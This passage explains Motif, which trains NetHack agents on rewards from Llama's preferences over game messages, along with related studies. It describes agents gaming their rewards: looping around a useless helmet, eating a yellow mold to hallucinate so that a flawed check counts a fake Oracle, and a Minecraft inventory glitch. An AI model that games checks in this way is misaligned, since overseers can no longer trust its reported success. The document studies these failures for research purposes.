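However, Llama's prompt was not entirely independent of the score, because its hint named some of the main ways to earn points. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a "zero-knowledge" prompt without the hint. Motif's reward still led to good scores, so Llama could apparently infer from its own knowledge what counts as good play. Adding the hint improved the scores considerably.

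A high score is also weak evidence of progress towards winning. According to *MaestroMotif* (2024), an agent can score very highly by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. The agents in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) earn their main reward for revealing new parts of the map rather than for raising the score, because the score has no upper limit and an agent could raise it forever without leaving the first level. This concern applies most to the agent with Motif's reward alone, which succeeded by surviving carefully, but the agent with both rewards used its fighting skills to go deeper.

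A test 15 times as long suggests that Motif does more than speed up early learning. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the score task for 30 billion steps, with 5 seeds. Motif still beat an agent trained on the score alone. They also added Motif's reward to SOL, their method in which a controller switches between policies with separate rewards. SOL with Motif did significantly better than Motif alone, and they found the same trends with two other characters. Mikael Henaff also worked on the original Motif, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

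### Staircases and novelty

The staircase tasks avoid the problems with the score, because the agent has to reach a particular depth. In the easiest version, it earns 50 points for entering the second level of the dungeon. Motif learned this in fewer steps than the other methods, but by the end Random Network Distillation had a higher success rate, so a novelty bonus is apparently enough when the agent only has to descend one staircase.

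In the harder versions, the agent has to enter the third or fourth level. Neither the agent with only the game's reward nor the one with Random Network Distillation ever succeeded. Motif made significant progress with its intrinsic reward alone and did even better with both rewards. When the agent had only the intrinsic reward, Klissarov and colleagues let the episode continue after it reached the goal. Ending the episode there would have cut off further rewards, and the agent might have learned to avoid the goal.

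Klissarov and colleagues also tested two newer novelty methods, trying several settings for each method, including intrinsic weights from 0.0001 to 10. NovelD resembles Random Network Distillation but also accounts for how often the agent has met a situation in the current episode. E3B learns which features of the game matter by predicting the agent's actions from their effects, and measures novelty in those features. None of the novelty methods significantly improved on the game's own reward in the score task. The results on the fourth level are less clear. Random Network Distillation had no success in the main comparison, but the appendix reports gains for some of the other methods when the agent also received the game's reward. No novelty method performed nearly as well as Motif overall.

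Motif uses the game's messages and Llama's judgement of them, both of which these methods lack. To separate their effects, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value of 1, so the agent earned a reward for any new message, good or bad. This version was not competitive with Motif either, so the content of the messages matters.

But the judgement behind the reward may not need to be very sophisticated. Zheng and colleagues tested a reward that used no language model. They added up the word vectors in each message and measured how similar the sum was to the sum for a written goal, Motif's hint about monsters, gold and stairs. This reward came close to Motif or matched it on the score and sparse-reward tasks. In the early game, matching messages to a few well-chosen words seems to achieve much of what Llama's judgement does. Llama's own knowledge shows more clearly in the results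 with the zero-knowledge prompt, which did not include those words.

### Which messages earned the most

Klissarov and colleagues ranked a set of messages by the value the reward model gave them. "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and "You find a hidden passage." were near the top, along with messages about moving a boulder, going down stairs and killing monsters. Many of these events are useful mainly because they lead to something else, such as the gold or the staircase behind a door, so rewarding them immediately makes credit assignment easier.

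Some other high values are harder to defend. "It's a wall." is among the favourites, although bumping into a wall achieves nothing. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages, which can raise a message's value whatever the events in it are worth. NetHack often joins several events into one message, and one of the favourites describes hitting a young naga, a snake-like monster, and then being bitten by it. Dividing by the count limits the damage, since even an overvalued message gives its full reward only once per episode.

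Messages about invalid commands, attacks on peaceful characters and failed kicks are at the bottom of the ranking. The message "You swap places with your kitten." is also there, although it describes an ordinary, harmless move.

### Steering the agent by changing the prompt

Because the reward comes from a written prompt, a user can change the agent's aims by rewriting a sentence or two. Klissarov and colleagues had Llama judge the same 500,000 pairs again with three different instructions. They then trained a new reward model and new agents for each, and compared the agents with ones from the zero-knowledge prompt. The figures are averages over 5 seeds:

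| Agent | Llama should prefer agents that | Llama should never prefer agents that | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gold Collector | maximise their gold | fight or go down | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| The Descender | go down as far as possible | fight or collect gold | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
| The Monster Slayer | fight | collect gold or go down | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

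The Descender's gain was probably small because its task is harder. Coins and weak monsters are common on the first levels, so an agent that looks for them will find more. Going deeper requires a character strong enough to survive there, and the prompt told Llama never to prefer agents that fight. The messages that rose most in the Descender's ranking were mostly about doors and other signs of exploration, and none mentioned stairs. Going down stairs already had a high value under the ordinary prompt, so the new instruction may have added little.

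The rankings also show how literally the reward reflected the instructions. For the Gold Collector, messages about small amounts of gold rose in value, as did "You hear someone counting money," which means there is gold somewhere on the level. For the Monster Slayer, messages about hitting and missing a newt both rose, since both are signs of combat. The prompt to confirm an attack on the character's own dog also rose, although the ordinary reward model had discouraged it.

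A language model also has a clear advantage over word matching for steering an agent. Zheng and colleagues wrote two opposite goals, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold. Their word-matching reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because the goals contain nearly the same words. When a language model labelled the messages instead, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

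Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made no significant difference on the score task but a large one on the task of finding the Oracle. Motif's success rate of about 30 percent on the Oracle task came largely from an unintended trick.

### A helmet the agent can't wear

Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent in the count term and the threshold, and Motif's score was stable over a wide range of both. However, the method failed with an exponent of 0, which removes the effect of the count, so that a message earns its full value every time. The reward derived from Llama's preferences encouraged the agent to seek out objects such as armour and weapons, which is standard advice for NetHack, but the agent had no action for using them and got stuck in endless loops around them.

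The cause is that these tasks allow fewer actions than the full game. Küttler and colleagues limited their agents to moving, searching, kicking and eating, a subset of the environment's 93 actions. Henaff and colleagues explain that the set includes searching to find secret doors, kicking to open locked ones, and eating to keep the character from starving. The agents cannot put on a helmet or wield a sword.

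A simplified example shows how the loop can pay. Suppose a helmet lies on the floor, the message about it has a value of 1, and the message appears whenever the agent steps onto that square. The agent has just seen it for the first time. It can step off and on again every two steps, or it can walk to a door 40 steps away and earn 1 for opening it. With a discount factor of 0.99, these are the returns:

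| | Stay with the helmet | Walk to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Without the count | 49 | 0.67 |
| With the count cubed | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The count soon reduces the helmet's reward to almost nothing, so the door becomes the better choice. Without the count, the agent would need an extremely large reward elsewhere to make leaving worthwhile.

Llama correctly judged that a helmet is useful to a human NetHack player, who can put it on and survive more fights. In reinforcement learning, however, the value of finding a helmet depends on the policy that follows, and every policy available to this agent leaves the helmet unused. Llama in effect estimated the value for a player with all of NetHack's commands, and the reward model used that estimate to reward an agent with only a few of them. This is a failure of grounding, because nothing connected Llama's correct knowledge about helmets to the actions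 this agent could take. The game's messages could not provide the connection, since "You see here an orcish helm." reads the same whether or not the agent can wear one.

The missing actions are only part of the explanation. Any reward that an agent can collect repeatedly without penalty encourages it to loop, like the agent in the first example that kept picking up and dropping its key. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar failure with their word-matching reward. Without the count, their agents had a success rate of zero on all three tasks, even though they had additional actions for drinking potions and casting spells. The lack of grounding explains why the agent valued an object that was useless to it, but it never moved on because it could collect the same reward repeatedly.

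The count term therefore limits the effect of Llama's mistaken preferences but does not correct them. The agent still earns a full reward for the first helmet it finds in each episode, and another for the first sword. Llama was used only before the agent started playing, so it could not detect the problem, and the reward model did not change afterwards. The researchers added the count term, taking the idea of dividing by a count from earlier work on exploration.

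Listing the available actions in the prompt might have prevented some of these mistakes, but such a list can also be misleading. Eating was among the agent's actions, yet at first the agent could not eat most of the food it carried. After the eat command, NetHack asks the player to type the letter of an item, and the agent often had no way to type that letter. Klissarov and colleagues had to change the environment so that the command picks an item at random. A language model given the list could reasonably have recommended eating, and only trying to eat in the game would have shown that the action did not work.

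## The Oracle task: how the agent earned its reward by hallucinating

The command for eating caused trouble elsewhere, but it also made Motif's most surprising result possible. On the Oracle task, an agent trained on both the game's reward and Motif's intrinsic reward succeeded about 30 percent of the time. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human games. But they also found that the agent almost never went past the first level of the dungeon, where the Oracle never appears.

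### What counts as finding the Oracle

The Oracle lives in Delphi, a level that NetHack places somewhere between the fifth and the ninth. Küttler and colleagues, who designed the task, considered it difficult because the agent has to go down several staircases and often explore each level exhaustively to find the next staircase. They describe a reward of 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, while Klissarov and colleagues report a reward of 50.

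A short program declares the task solved if the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's own symbol, according to *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (D'Oro, 2023). D'Oro led the work on Motif with Klissarov.

The program reads the map as the player sees it, which in NetHack isn't always what is really there. To a hallucinating character, every monster looks like some other monster, and its appearance keeps changing at random. The program doesn't account for this, so the agent can earn the full reward when a rat happens to look like the Oracle.

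### How the trick works

The agent's successful games on the first level went roughly like this:

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of steps until it comes across a yellow mold, a fungus that never moves. NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* page describes these as quite rare.
2. It kills the mold. This carries some risk, because a mold can stun a character who hits it without killing it. A player could avoid that by throwing something from a distance, but the agent has no command for throwing.
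3. It eats the corpse, which is poisonous and always causes hallucination.
4. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
5. The monster's appearance keeps changing. When it looks like the Oracle, the program pays the reward and the episode ends.

A reader who knew NetHack well doubted the last two steps in the comments under D'Oro's post. The game has about 385 kinds of monster. If each is equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in n turns is

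1 − (384/385)ⁿ

This chance reaches 30 percent only after about 137 turns next to a monster, and a character at the first experience level would rarely survive that long. One of Motif's two lead researchers looked more closely at the agent's behaviour and found that it stood still and pressed Enter until the monster looked like the Oracle. Pressing Enter changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without any time passing in the game, so the monster can't attack. By the same formula, about 885 presses give a 90 percent chance of success. The difficult part is therefore surviving until a mold turns up and then eating it.

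The agent discovered the trick by trial and error, without any suggestion from Llama, although Llama's preferences probably made the first steps more likely. Besides messages about killing monsters, Motif's reward model gave high values to two prompts that offer the character a corpse, including "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" Since Motif counts each wording separately, the first yellow mold corpse in an episode could earn its full reward even if the agent had already found several rat corpses. An agent that fights new monsters and steps onto their corpses needs only a few more actions to start hallucinating.

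Once the trick had worked by accident, the task's own reward took over, since a single success outweighed thousands of new messages.

Motif's reward does not seem to have encouraged hallucination for its own sake. The message "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack shows when a hallucination wears off, was among the lowest-valued. Motif's threshold removed the penalty for this message, so the agent had no need to keep hallucinating to avoid it.

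### A reworded prompt and a stricter task

Klissarov and colleagues tried the Oracle task again with a reward based on a slightly different prompt. They had originally asked Llama to compare two "descriptions". This time they called the descriptions "messages", asked Llama to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was most likely to show improvement towards the goal of the game. They kept the same hint about monsters, gold and stairs, and the same 500,000 pairs. With the new reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

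Neither prompt mentions the Oracle or hallucination, and nothing in their wording suggests that only one would lead to cheating. The new prompt changed some of Llama's answers and therefore the values of some messages, which was apparently enough to lead the agent to a different strategy. Klissarov and colleagues did not find which of the changes mattered. The new prompt made no significant difference on the score task, where an agent can do well in many ways. The Oracle task defines success much more narrowly, so a small change in what the agent practises can decide which route it finds. D'Oro concludes that engineers might hardly be able to predict whether such a system will behave as intended.

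Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole in a version of the task named "oracle-sober", where standing next to the Oracle counts only if the character is not hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still solved this version, though less often than the original. An agent with Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than the methods without Motif. The combined rewards could therefore train an agent to reach the real Oracle, but the first agent had learned an easier way to collect the same 50 points.

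They expected a more specific prompt to raise the success rate on the stricter task. The dungeon splits into two branches and the Oracle is in only one of them, so the prompt could tell Llama to prefer progress in that branch. The general hint about going down stairs does not include this information.

The follow-up project *MaestroMotif* replaced the Oracle task with a test of whether agents could reach Delphi. The reason it gives is that a player has to pass through Delphi to win the game but does not have to deal with the Oracle. Although this reason is unrelated to cheating, the change should also prevent the hallucination trick, since hallucination alters how monsters look but not which level the character is on.

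### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues saw this as an example of a more general phenomenon, which they named misalignment by composition. They defined it as an agent learning misaligned behaviour from a combination of rewards, although optimising each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour. "Aligned" here means roughly that the agent does what people intended or would consider sensible. The agent learned the trick only when they added the task's reward to Motif's. With Motif's reward alone, it explored, fought and survived much as a careful human player would.

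Part of the paper's evidence that Motif's reward is aligned comes from the character's pet. Every game starts with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, which helps kill monsters. An agent trained on the game's score killed its pet 99.4 percent of the time, with a spread of 0.63 percentage points. Killing the pet earned the agent points and left more monsters for it to kill for points. An agent trained only on Motif's reward killed its pet 33.4 percent of the time and still scored higher.

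This is a large improvement, but the second figure has a spread of 25.14 percentage points, so it is a rough estimate. On average, the agent still killed its pet in a third of its games, which few human players would do. It also may not have learned to protect the pet, since the threshold also removes the penalty for kicking it. The agent may have killed the pet less often only because Motif's reward lacked the score's strong incentive to do so. The comparison also shows that a game's own reward can produce bad behaviour without a second reward.

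The evidence about the task's reward is weaker still. D'Oro reports that the agent trained on this reward alone never found the Oracle and didn't learn anything. It could not have cheated, because it lacked the skill to survive until a yellow mold appeared and never received a reward to learn from, so we can learn little from its behaviour about what the reward encourages. D'Oro partly concedes this, describing the behaviour under the two separate rewards as "either an incompetent or a competent one" and adding that one of the rewards gives the agent more capabilities.

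The program that checked for the Oracle was flawed even without Motif's reward. It gave a reward of 50 for reaching either the real Oracle or a hallucinated one. Because agents discount later rewards, whichever one the agent could reach sooner was worth more. A skilled enough agent with only this reward would therefore have had a strong incentive to learn to hallucinate the Oracle. The definition requires that each reward lead to aligned behaviour when the agent optimises it, and the task's reward met this requirement only because the agent optimised it so badly.

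The stricter version of the task comes closest to testing the two explanations. It kept the combination of rewards but removed the flaw in the check, and the agent reached the real Oracle. Combining the rewards was therefore not enough to cause the cheating without the flawed check. A fuller test would train an agent to survive using Motif's reward, then remove that reward and continue training with the task's reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate, the cause would be its skill rather than the combination of rewards.

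Adding Motif's reward to the task's reward can also favour behaviour that neither designer wanted, because Motif's reward does not have the form that guarantees an unchanged best policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, shows that a reward that even slightly mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else can lead to severe misalignment. Motif also rewards means, such as opening doors, but on the Oracle task the agent pursued the task's own reward and got it. An agent misled by such a mixture would have gone on opening doors and neglected the Oracle, as the agent stuck at the helmet did with its armour.

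Still, the concept is a useful practical warning. A designer who tested each reward separately would have seen one agent do nothing and another play sensibly, and would have had no reason to expect that combining the rewards would lead to cheating. D'Oro suspects that similar problems could affect chat models, because developers often train them on several rewards at once.

### More skill, same loophole

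Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasize skill in their later retelling of the Oracle case. It appears in *AI Finds A Way*, their collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built them. They list the case among the newly documented ones and thank Klissarov for submitting an anecdote, although their account does not quote anyone directly. They give the success rate as 40 percent, whereas the original paper and D'Oro's post both give about 30.

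According to Dharna and colleagues, Motif's creators speculated that the intrinsic reward had helped the agent explore better and reach rarer parts of the game. Earlier methods had not found the trick because they never reached those parts. Dharna and colleagues therefore regard the case as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a much more competent agent. They conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of loopholes just because earlier agents found none.

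An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the game consists of equally dangerous stretches and that the agent survives each one with probability s. Reaching the real Oracle takes 12 stretches, so the agent succeeds with probability s¹². The trick takes only 4 stretches, but a yellow mold turns up in time in just 40 percent of games, so its probability of success is 0.4 × s⁴. Either route pays 50. Leaving out discounting, these are the average rewards per game:

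| Chance of surviving a stretch (invented) | Trick | Real Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 16.3 | 27.0 |

The weakest agent would succeed with the trick only once in 25,000 games, even if it already knew all the steps. It would probably learn nothing, and its reward would look harmless. At 80 percent, the trick is the better choice, so an agent that learns well will cheat. Above about 89 percent, the real Oracle earns more reward than the trick. The rows differ only in the agent's skill, not in the task's reward.

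Disallowing hallucination removes the middle column. The agent that survives 80 percent of stretches then has to look for the real Oracle, and its success rate drops from 16 to 7 percent. The real agent's success rate also fell when Klissarov and colleagues did the same.

Whether enough skill always puts an end to cheating depends on the assumption about the mold. If the agent also became so good at finding molds that one turned up in time in every game, the trick would earn more reward at every level of skill short of perfect survival. Its success rate would be s⁴, which is higher than s¹² when s is between 0 and 1.

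The calculation also treats skill as a single number, but the results with the reworded prompt suggest that the kind of skill matters too. Both prompts made the agent capable enough to earn the task's reward, and the same flawed program checked for the Oracle, yet only one agent relied on hallucination. That difference is hard to explain by the amount of skill alone, unless one prompt happened to produce a much stronger agent. Klissarov and colleagues are therefore right that the choice of intrinsic reward mattered, even though the loophole was in the task's reward.

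Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in Minecraft. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate people in online videos, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. The agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by clicking on the recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward program counted this as success, but the item was unusable. The agent received a reward for a crafting table, for example, but could not use it to make a wooden pickaxe.

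Another version of the agent had extra training on the first few minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools. This version did not take the shortcut. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly, which let it reach the larger rewards that depend on having real tools. In the Oracle task, the agent had no later reward to lose by taking the shortcut, because the episode ended as soon as it saw the Oracle.

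## Judging against acting: one comparison across four domains

The tests of Motif compared agents trained on different rewards, but they did not show how well a language model would have played the game itself. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) compared judging with acting in NetHack and three other domains. One language model chose every action directly, while others only made judgements, which the researchers turned into rewards for training agents.

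### The player and the judges

The four domains differ mainly in what an action looks like:

- MiniWob-Hard consists of five tasks on small web pages, such as ticking checkboxes or playing tic-tac-toe. The researchers picked them because earlier systems had done poorly on them. An action is a short command to type some text or click on something.
- Wordle is a word game in which the player guesses a hidden word, and colours then show which letters are correct. An action is a guess from a list of 200 words.
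- NetHack has the same set-up as in the work on Motif.
- MetaWorld is a simulation of a robot arm, here with three tasks: opening a drawer, a soccer task and a sweeping task. An action is a small motor command, and the arm needs many of them in quick succession.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the player. Its prompt contained the task, the recent history, worked examples, and instructions to reason step by step, then look for problems in its answer and revise it. It had to use each domain's basic actions, without ready-made skills such as "go to the door".

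The judges were Llama 3 for the three text domains and PaliGemma, a small model that reads images, for MetaWorld. The judges had a simpler prompt and no chance to revise. The agents trained on their judgements received no reward from the task itself. The researchers reused training settings from earlier work without tuning them, and they did not fine-tune any language model for the main comparison. They measured success rates, except in NetHack, where they used the score as a share of the highest they recorded, and averaged all results over 10 seeds.

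GPT-4o was more capable than either judge, so the choice of models favoured acting over judging. But the judges rewarded an agent that could practise, while GPT-4o played without any training on the task.

### Four kinds of reward

Before comparing judges with the player, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested four ways of getting a reward from a language model:

| Reward | How it works | Where it held up |
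|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The model chooses the better of two observations, and a reward model learns from the choices | All four domains |
| Direct scores | The model rates one observation from 0 to 5 | Almost as good as preferences in MiniWob-Hard, but well behind in NetHack |
| Program code | The model writes a program that computes the reward | Mainly where the program could read facts such as positions directly |
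| Similarity | A smaller model measures how closely the observation matches a written goal | Weakest of the four overall |

Direct scores probably did well in MiniWob-Hard because its episodes are short and vary little, so a coarse scale can separate most situations. A NetHack agent meets far more kinds of events, many of which would get the same score. Still, preferences may not be necessary in NetHack, since Zheng and colleagues' simple labels worked about as well as preferences there.

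The poor result for similarity also conflicts with the success of Zheng and colleagues' word-matching reward in NetHack. That reward used the vectors of single words, whereas Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues used a small model that converts a whole text into one vector. The poor result may therefore be due more to that model than to matching in general.

In MetaWorld, preferences and direct scores differ less than their names suggest. The preference prompt asked PaliGemma separately whether each of two images satisfied the task, and the score prompt asked it to rate from 0 to 5 how far one image achieved the task. PaliGemma's judgements were not reliable on every task, since agents trained on them succeeded in only 15 percent of attempts at sweeping.

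The researchers also compared preferences with human-designed rewards for each domain. Agents trained on preferences averaged 89.9 on a normalised scale across the four domains, and agents trained on the human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the MetaWorld judge for this comparison. They do not conclude that language models design better rewards than people, because an expert can always write more knowledge into a reward.

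### GPT-4o as a player

GPT-4o did about as well as the preference-trained agents in MiniWob-Hard, but much worse in Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. Of the four domains, MiniWob-Hard has the actions most like ordinary language. A command to click on a named button, for example, is close to an instruction a person would write. MetaWorld's motor commands for a robot arm are far from anything in a language model's training text.

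Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a version of Gemini Pro made little difference. Among the judges, Qwen 2.5 did about as well as Llama 3 in the text domains, but Llama 3.2-V, a version that reads images, was significantly better than PaliGemma in MetaWorld. The general pattern therefore does not depend on one model.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the preference-based reward as extra information while it played, and its performance did not change significantly. This reward, which rates how well the game is going, had been enough to train a much smaller agent, but GPT-4o apparently could not use it to choose good actions.

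### What the language model could predict

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues suspected that language models play badly because they lack knowledge of these games' dynamics and of what each action does. They tested this in two ways. In one test, the language model received the current observation and the agent's action, then had to pick the true next observation from a pair. In the other, it received two successive observations and had to pick the action that connected them. Both tests paired the right answer with a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The language model did relatively poorly on both.

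They also asked it to produce the next observation without any options:

| Domain | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | 65% (± 11.4) |
| Wordle | 28% (± 8.3) |
| NetHack | 0% |
| MetaWorld | not possible, since the model cannot produce images |

These percentages partly measure how predictable each domain is. In MiniWob-Hard, the player sees everything and nothing is random. In Wordle, the colours depend on the hidden word, so even a perfect player would often predict them wrongly. A NetHack screen depends on unexplored parts of the map, how monsters move and chance in every fight. Even human experts who play well couldn't reliably predict all of it. The two-option tests are fairer, because a random alternative should usually be easy to rule out.

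The researchers think poor prediction could explain the weak play in every domain except Wordle, where they think something else must also contribute.

A later experiment gives more reason for doubt. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict what would happen next in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an apple. One version learned from the true next observations. A second learned from real observations that belonged to other moments in the game, so its targets were wrong. A third received its reward by coin flip, whatever it predicted. They then tested how well each version predicted and how well it played:

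| Training | Correct predictions | Success with a list of valid actions | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

The model trained on wrong observations predicted less accurately than the untrained one but succeeded three times as often when it had the list, so most of the benefit came from something other than better prediction. Che and colleagues found that the trained models compared alternative actions more often and repeated themselves less.

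Knowing which actions are possible seems to matter more. The untrained model failed to carry out any action on 98 percent of its steps without a list of valid actions, and on 63 percent with the list. This fits the part of Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues' explanation about actions better than the part about predicting the next observation. But ALFWorld is much simpler than NetHack, and GPT-4o is stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment does not show why GPT-4o failed.

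### Judging progress without predicting the next screen

A language model can judge a game it cannot predict because the two abilities require different information. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = the average of r + γV(s′) over the states s′ that the action may lead to

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. A player without practice has to estimate both where each action leads and how good the resulting state is. A judge needs only the second estimate. By the time it compares two messages, the agent has acted and the game has produced the results. The agent then learns from many attempts which of its actions tend to bring about the states that the judge prefers.

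A judge still needs some knowledge of the dynamics, meaning how the game's state changes. Without the rule that keys open doors, for example, there would be no reason to value a key. But this knowledge is much coarser than a prediction of the next screen.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues propose that the preferences work because the resulting reward resembles a value function. They illustrate this in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The reward model gave high values to picking up the key and opening the door, well before the agent reached the goal. An agent trained on this reward learned the task in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

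They also measured the resemblance in Wordle. They programmed a nearly optimal player and estimated its value function by averaging the results of many games. They then calculated the correlation between this value function and the reward from Llama 3's preferences, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation was almost perfect, but it was very poor when they changed the meaning of the colours without giving Llama the new meanings.

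NetHack and MetaWorld had no such player, so the comparison there used the value functions of agents at different stages of training. Llama's preferences correlated better with the value functions of later, more skilled agents than with those of early ones. They also correlated better with these value functions than with the domain's own reward. Llama's judgement of a message therefore reflected the agent's prospects more than the points it was earning at that moment. Even late in training, the correlation was weaker than in Wordle.

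A correlation measures average agreement, but an agent learns to do whatever gets the most reward. If a reward is accurate for nearly all messages but far too high for one, the correlation barely changes, yet the agent may keep triggering that message for the whole episode. The NetHack agent that got stuck at a helmet did something similar.

Using a value function directly as a reward also causes a problem, even if the function is perfect. Suppose that reaching the goal gives 1 point and ends the episode, that γ is 0.9, and that the agent is one step away. The value of that position is 1. If the agent received this value as a reward at every step, it could wait there forever and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while finishing would earn only 1. A reward that resembles a value function therefore needs some protection against waiting, such as Motif's count or the potential-based form, which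 rewards only changes in value.

### Letting a guess stand in for the distant future

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) presents another way to use an approximate value function. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues cite it to explain why rewards from language models can help, but their agents learned from the preference reward in the usual way.

The method starts with a heuristic h, a guess at the value of each state under the best policy. It then changes both the reward and the discount factor:

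new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ × the average of h(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the agent relies on the guess, h. With λ = 1, the guess has no effect and the agent faces the original task. With λ = 0, the agent ignores everything after the next state and relies on h to account for it. The lower discount factor also removes most of the incentive to wait, because the agent gives little weight to collecting the same reward again later.

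In the key-and-door grid, suppose γ is 0.9, the goal gives 1 point, and the agent is standing beside the key. It needs six actions to finish: picking up the key, walking two steps to the door, opening it, and walking two steps to the goal. The goal's discounted value is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Once the agent has the key, five actions remain and the value is 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

If h is exactly right and λ is 0, picking up the key earns 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59 immediately, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. With λ = 0.5, half comes immediately, as 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.295, and the other half comes from later rewards. With λ = 1, picking up the key earns nothing at first, and the agent has to discover its value by reaching the goal. The total is 0.59 in every case, so an exact h makes the task easier without changing which plan is best.

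Now suppose that a useless helmet lies one step away. The language model values standing on it at 0.8, although the true value of that square is only 0.53, and its other guesses are correct. The agent can go for the key, or it can step onto the helmet and stay there:

| λ | New discount factor | Fetch the key and finish | Stay on the helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
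| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0 |

With λ at 0 or 0.5, the agent stays on the helmet. Above about 0.69, the key becomes the better choice despite the mistaken guess. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ during training, so the agent relies on the guess while it has little experience and on its own experience later.

They also proved that the shortfall of any policy, compared with the best one, is the sum of a regret term, which reflects how far the agent is from solving the altered task, and a bias term, which reflects how far the altered task leads away from the original one. A small λ makes the altered task quicker to learn, which helps reduce the regret, but it increases the bias if the guess is bad. When h equals the true value function, the bias is zero for every λ.

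In tasks that never end, adding the same constant to h in every state changes neither term. This suits preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula also determines values only up to a constant. But a judge has to be roughly right about how much better one state is than another, as well as about which is better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the relative order of the states matters, which is too strong in general. In the grid with λ = 0.8, valuing the helmet at 0.95 instead of 0.8 would raise the return from staying there to 0.61, and the agent would choose it over the key.

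Another of their examples shows how a poor player can still provide useful judgements. In a corridor of ten squares, they compared two heuristics, the value function of a policy that moved at random and that of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting square, but its value function was the better guide because it followed the same trend as the true one. An agent using it could find the best policy with λ at 0.5 or below, while an agent using the short-sighted policy's values did not find it at λ = 0.5.

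Potential-based rewards never change which policy is best, but they leave the discount factor as it was, so the agent still has to look far ahead. In a simulated reaching task with a sparse reward, Cheng and colleagues found that agents with potential-based rewards struggled to learn, while agents with the altered discount factor learned much faster from the same hand-written heuristic. But altering the discount factor removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so a bad heuristic can mislead the agent for as long as λ stays low.

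A heuristic can also become outdated as the agent improves and reaches new states. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues conclude from their version of the theory that the heuristic should change with the agent's play, but Motif's reward model is fixed.

### Is judging easier than acting?

In their paper on Motif, Klissarov and colleagues said they were guided by the principle that it is "often easier to evaluate than to generate". The comparison across four domains only partly supports this, because it did not compare judging alone with acting alone. In NetHack, for example, an agent trained on the judge's preferences over a very large number of steps, while GPT-4o had to choose well from the start.

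Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues addressed this with an additional experiment in which they also trained the language model that acts. These are the results after 1 million samples from the environment, with the computing compared to that of the preference method:

| Method | Success rate | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Small agent trained on preferences | 72% | 1 |
| Language model trained by trial and error | 9% | about 230 times as much |
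| Language model trained to imitate experts | 87% | about 350 times as much |

When the acting model also learned by trial and error, the preference method still did far better and used far fewer resources. But the best result came from an acting language model that had learned from a large set of expert examples. Language models can therefore learn to act well in such tasks, but using them as judges takes fewer resources when no expert examples are available.

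The action format also affected the results. GPT-4o matched the judges where actions were close to ordinary language, and it might have done better elsewhere with commands for whole skills. The researchers excluded such commands because they have to be designed separately for each domain. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means part of GPT-4o's disadvantage as a player came from having to turn plans into motor commands or single keystrokes.

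Errors can also matter less when a language model judges than when it plays. A reward model learns from many comparisons, so a few wrong answers may cancel out, whereas a single wrong move in NetHack can kill the character. A language model that was equally accurate at both jobs might therefore be more useful as a judge.

Not every form of judging was easy, either. Direct scores fell behind in NetHack, and similarity did poorly overall, although both evaluate a situation without choosing an action. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that language models of 2024 could often identify which of two observations showed more progress, and that a separate agent could learn from those answers in domains where the models themselves played badly.

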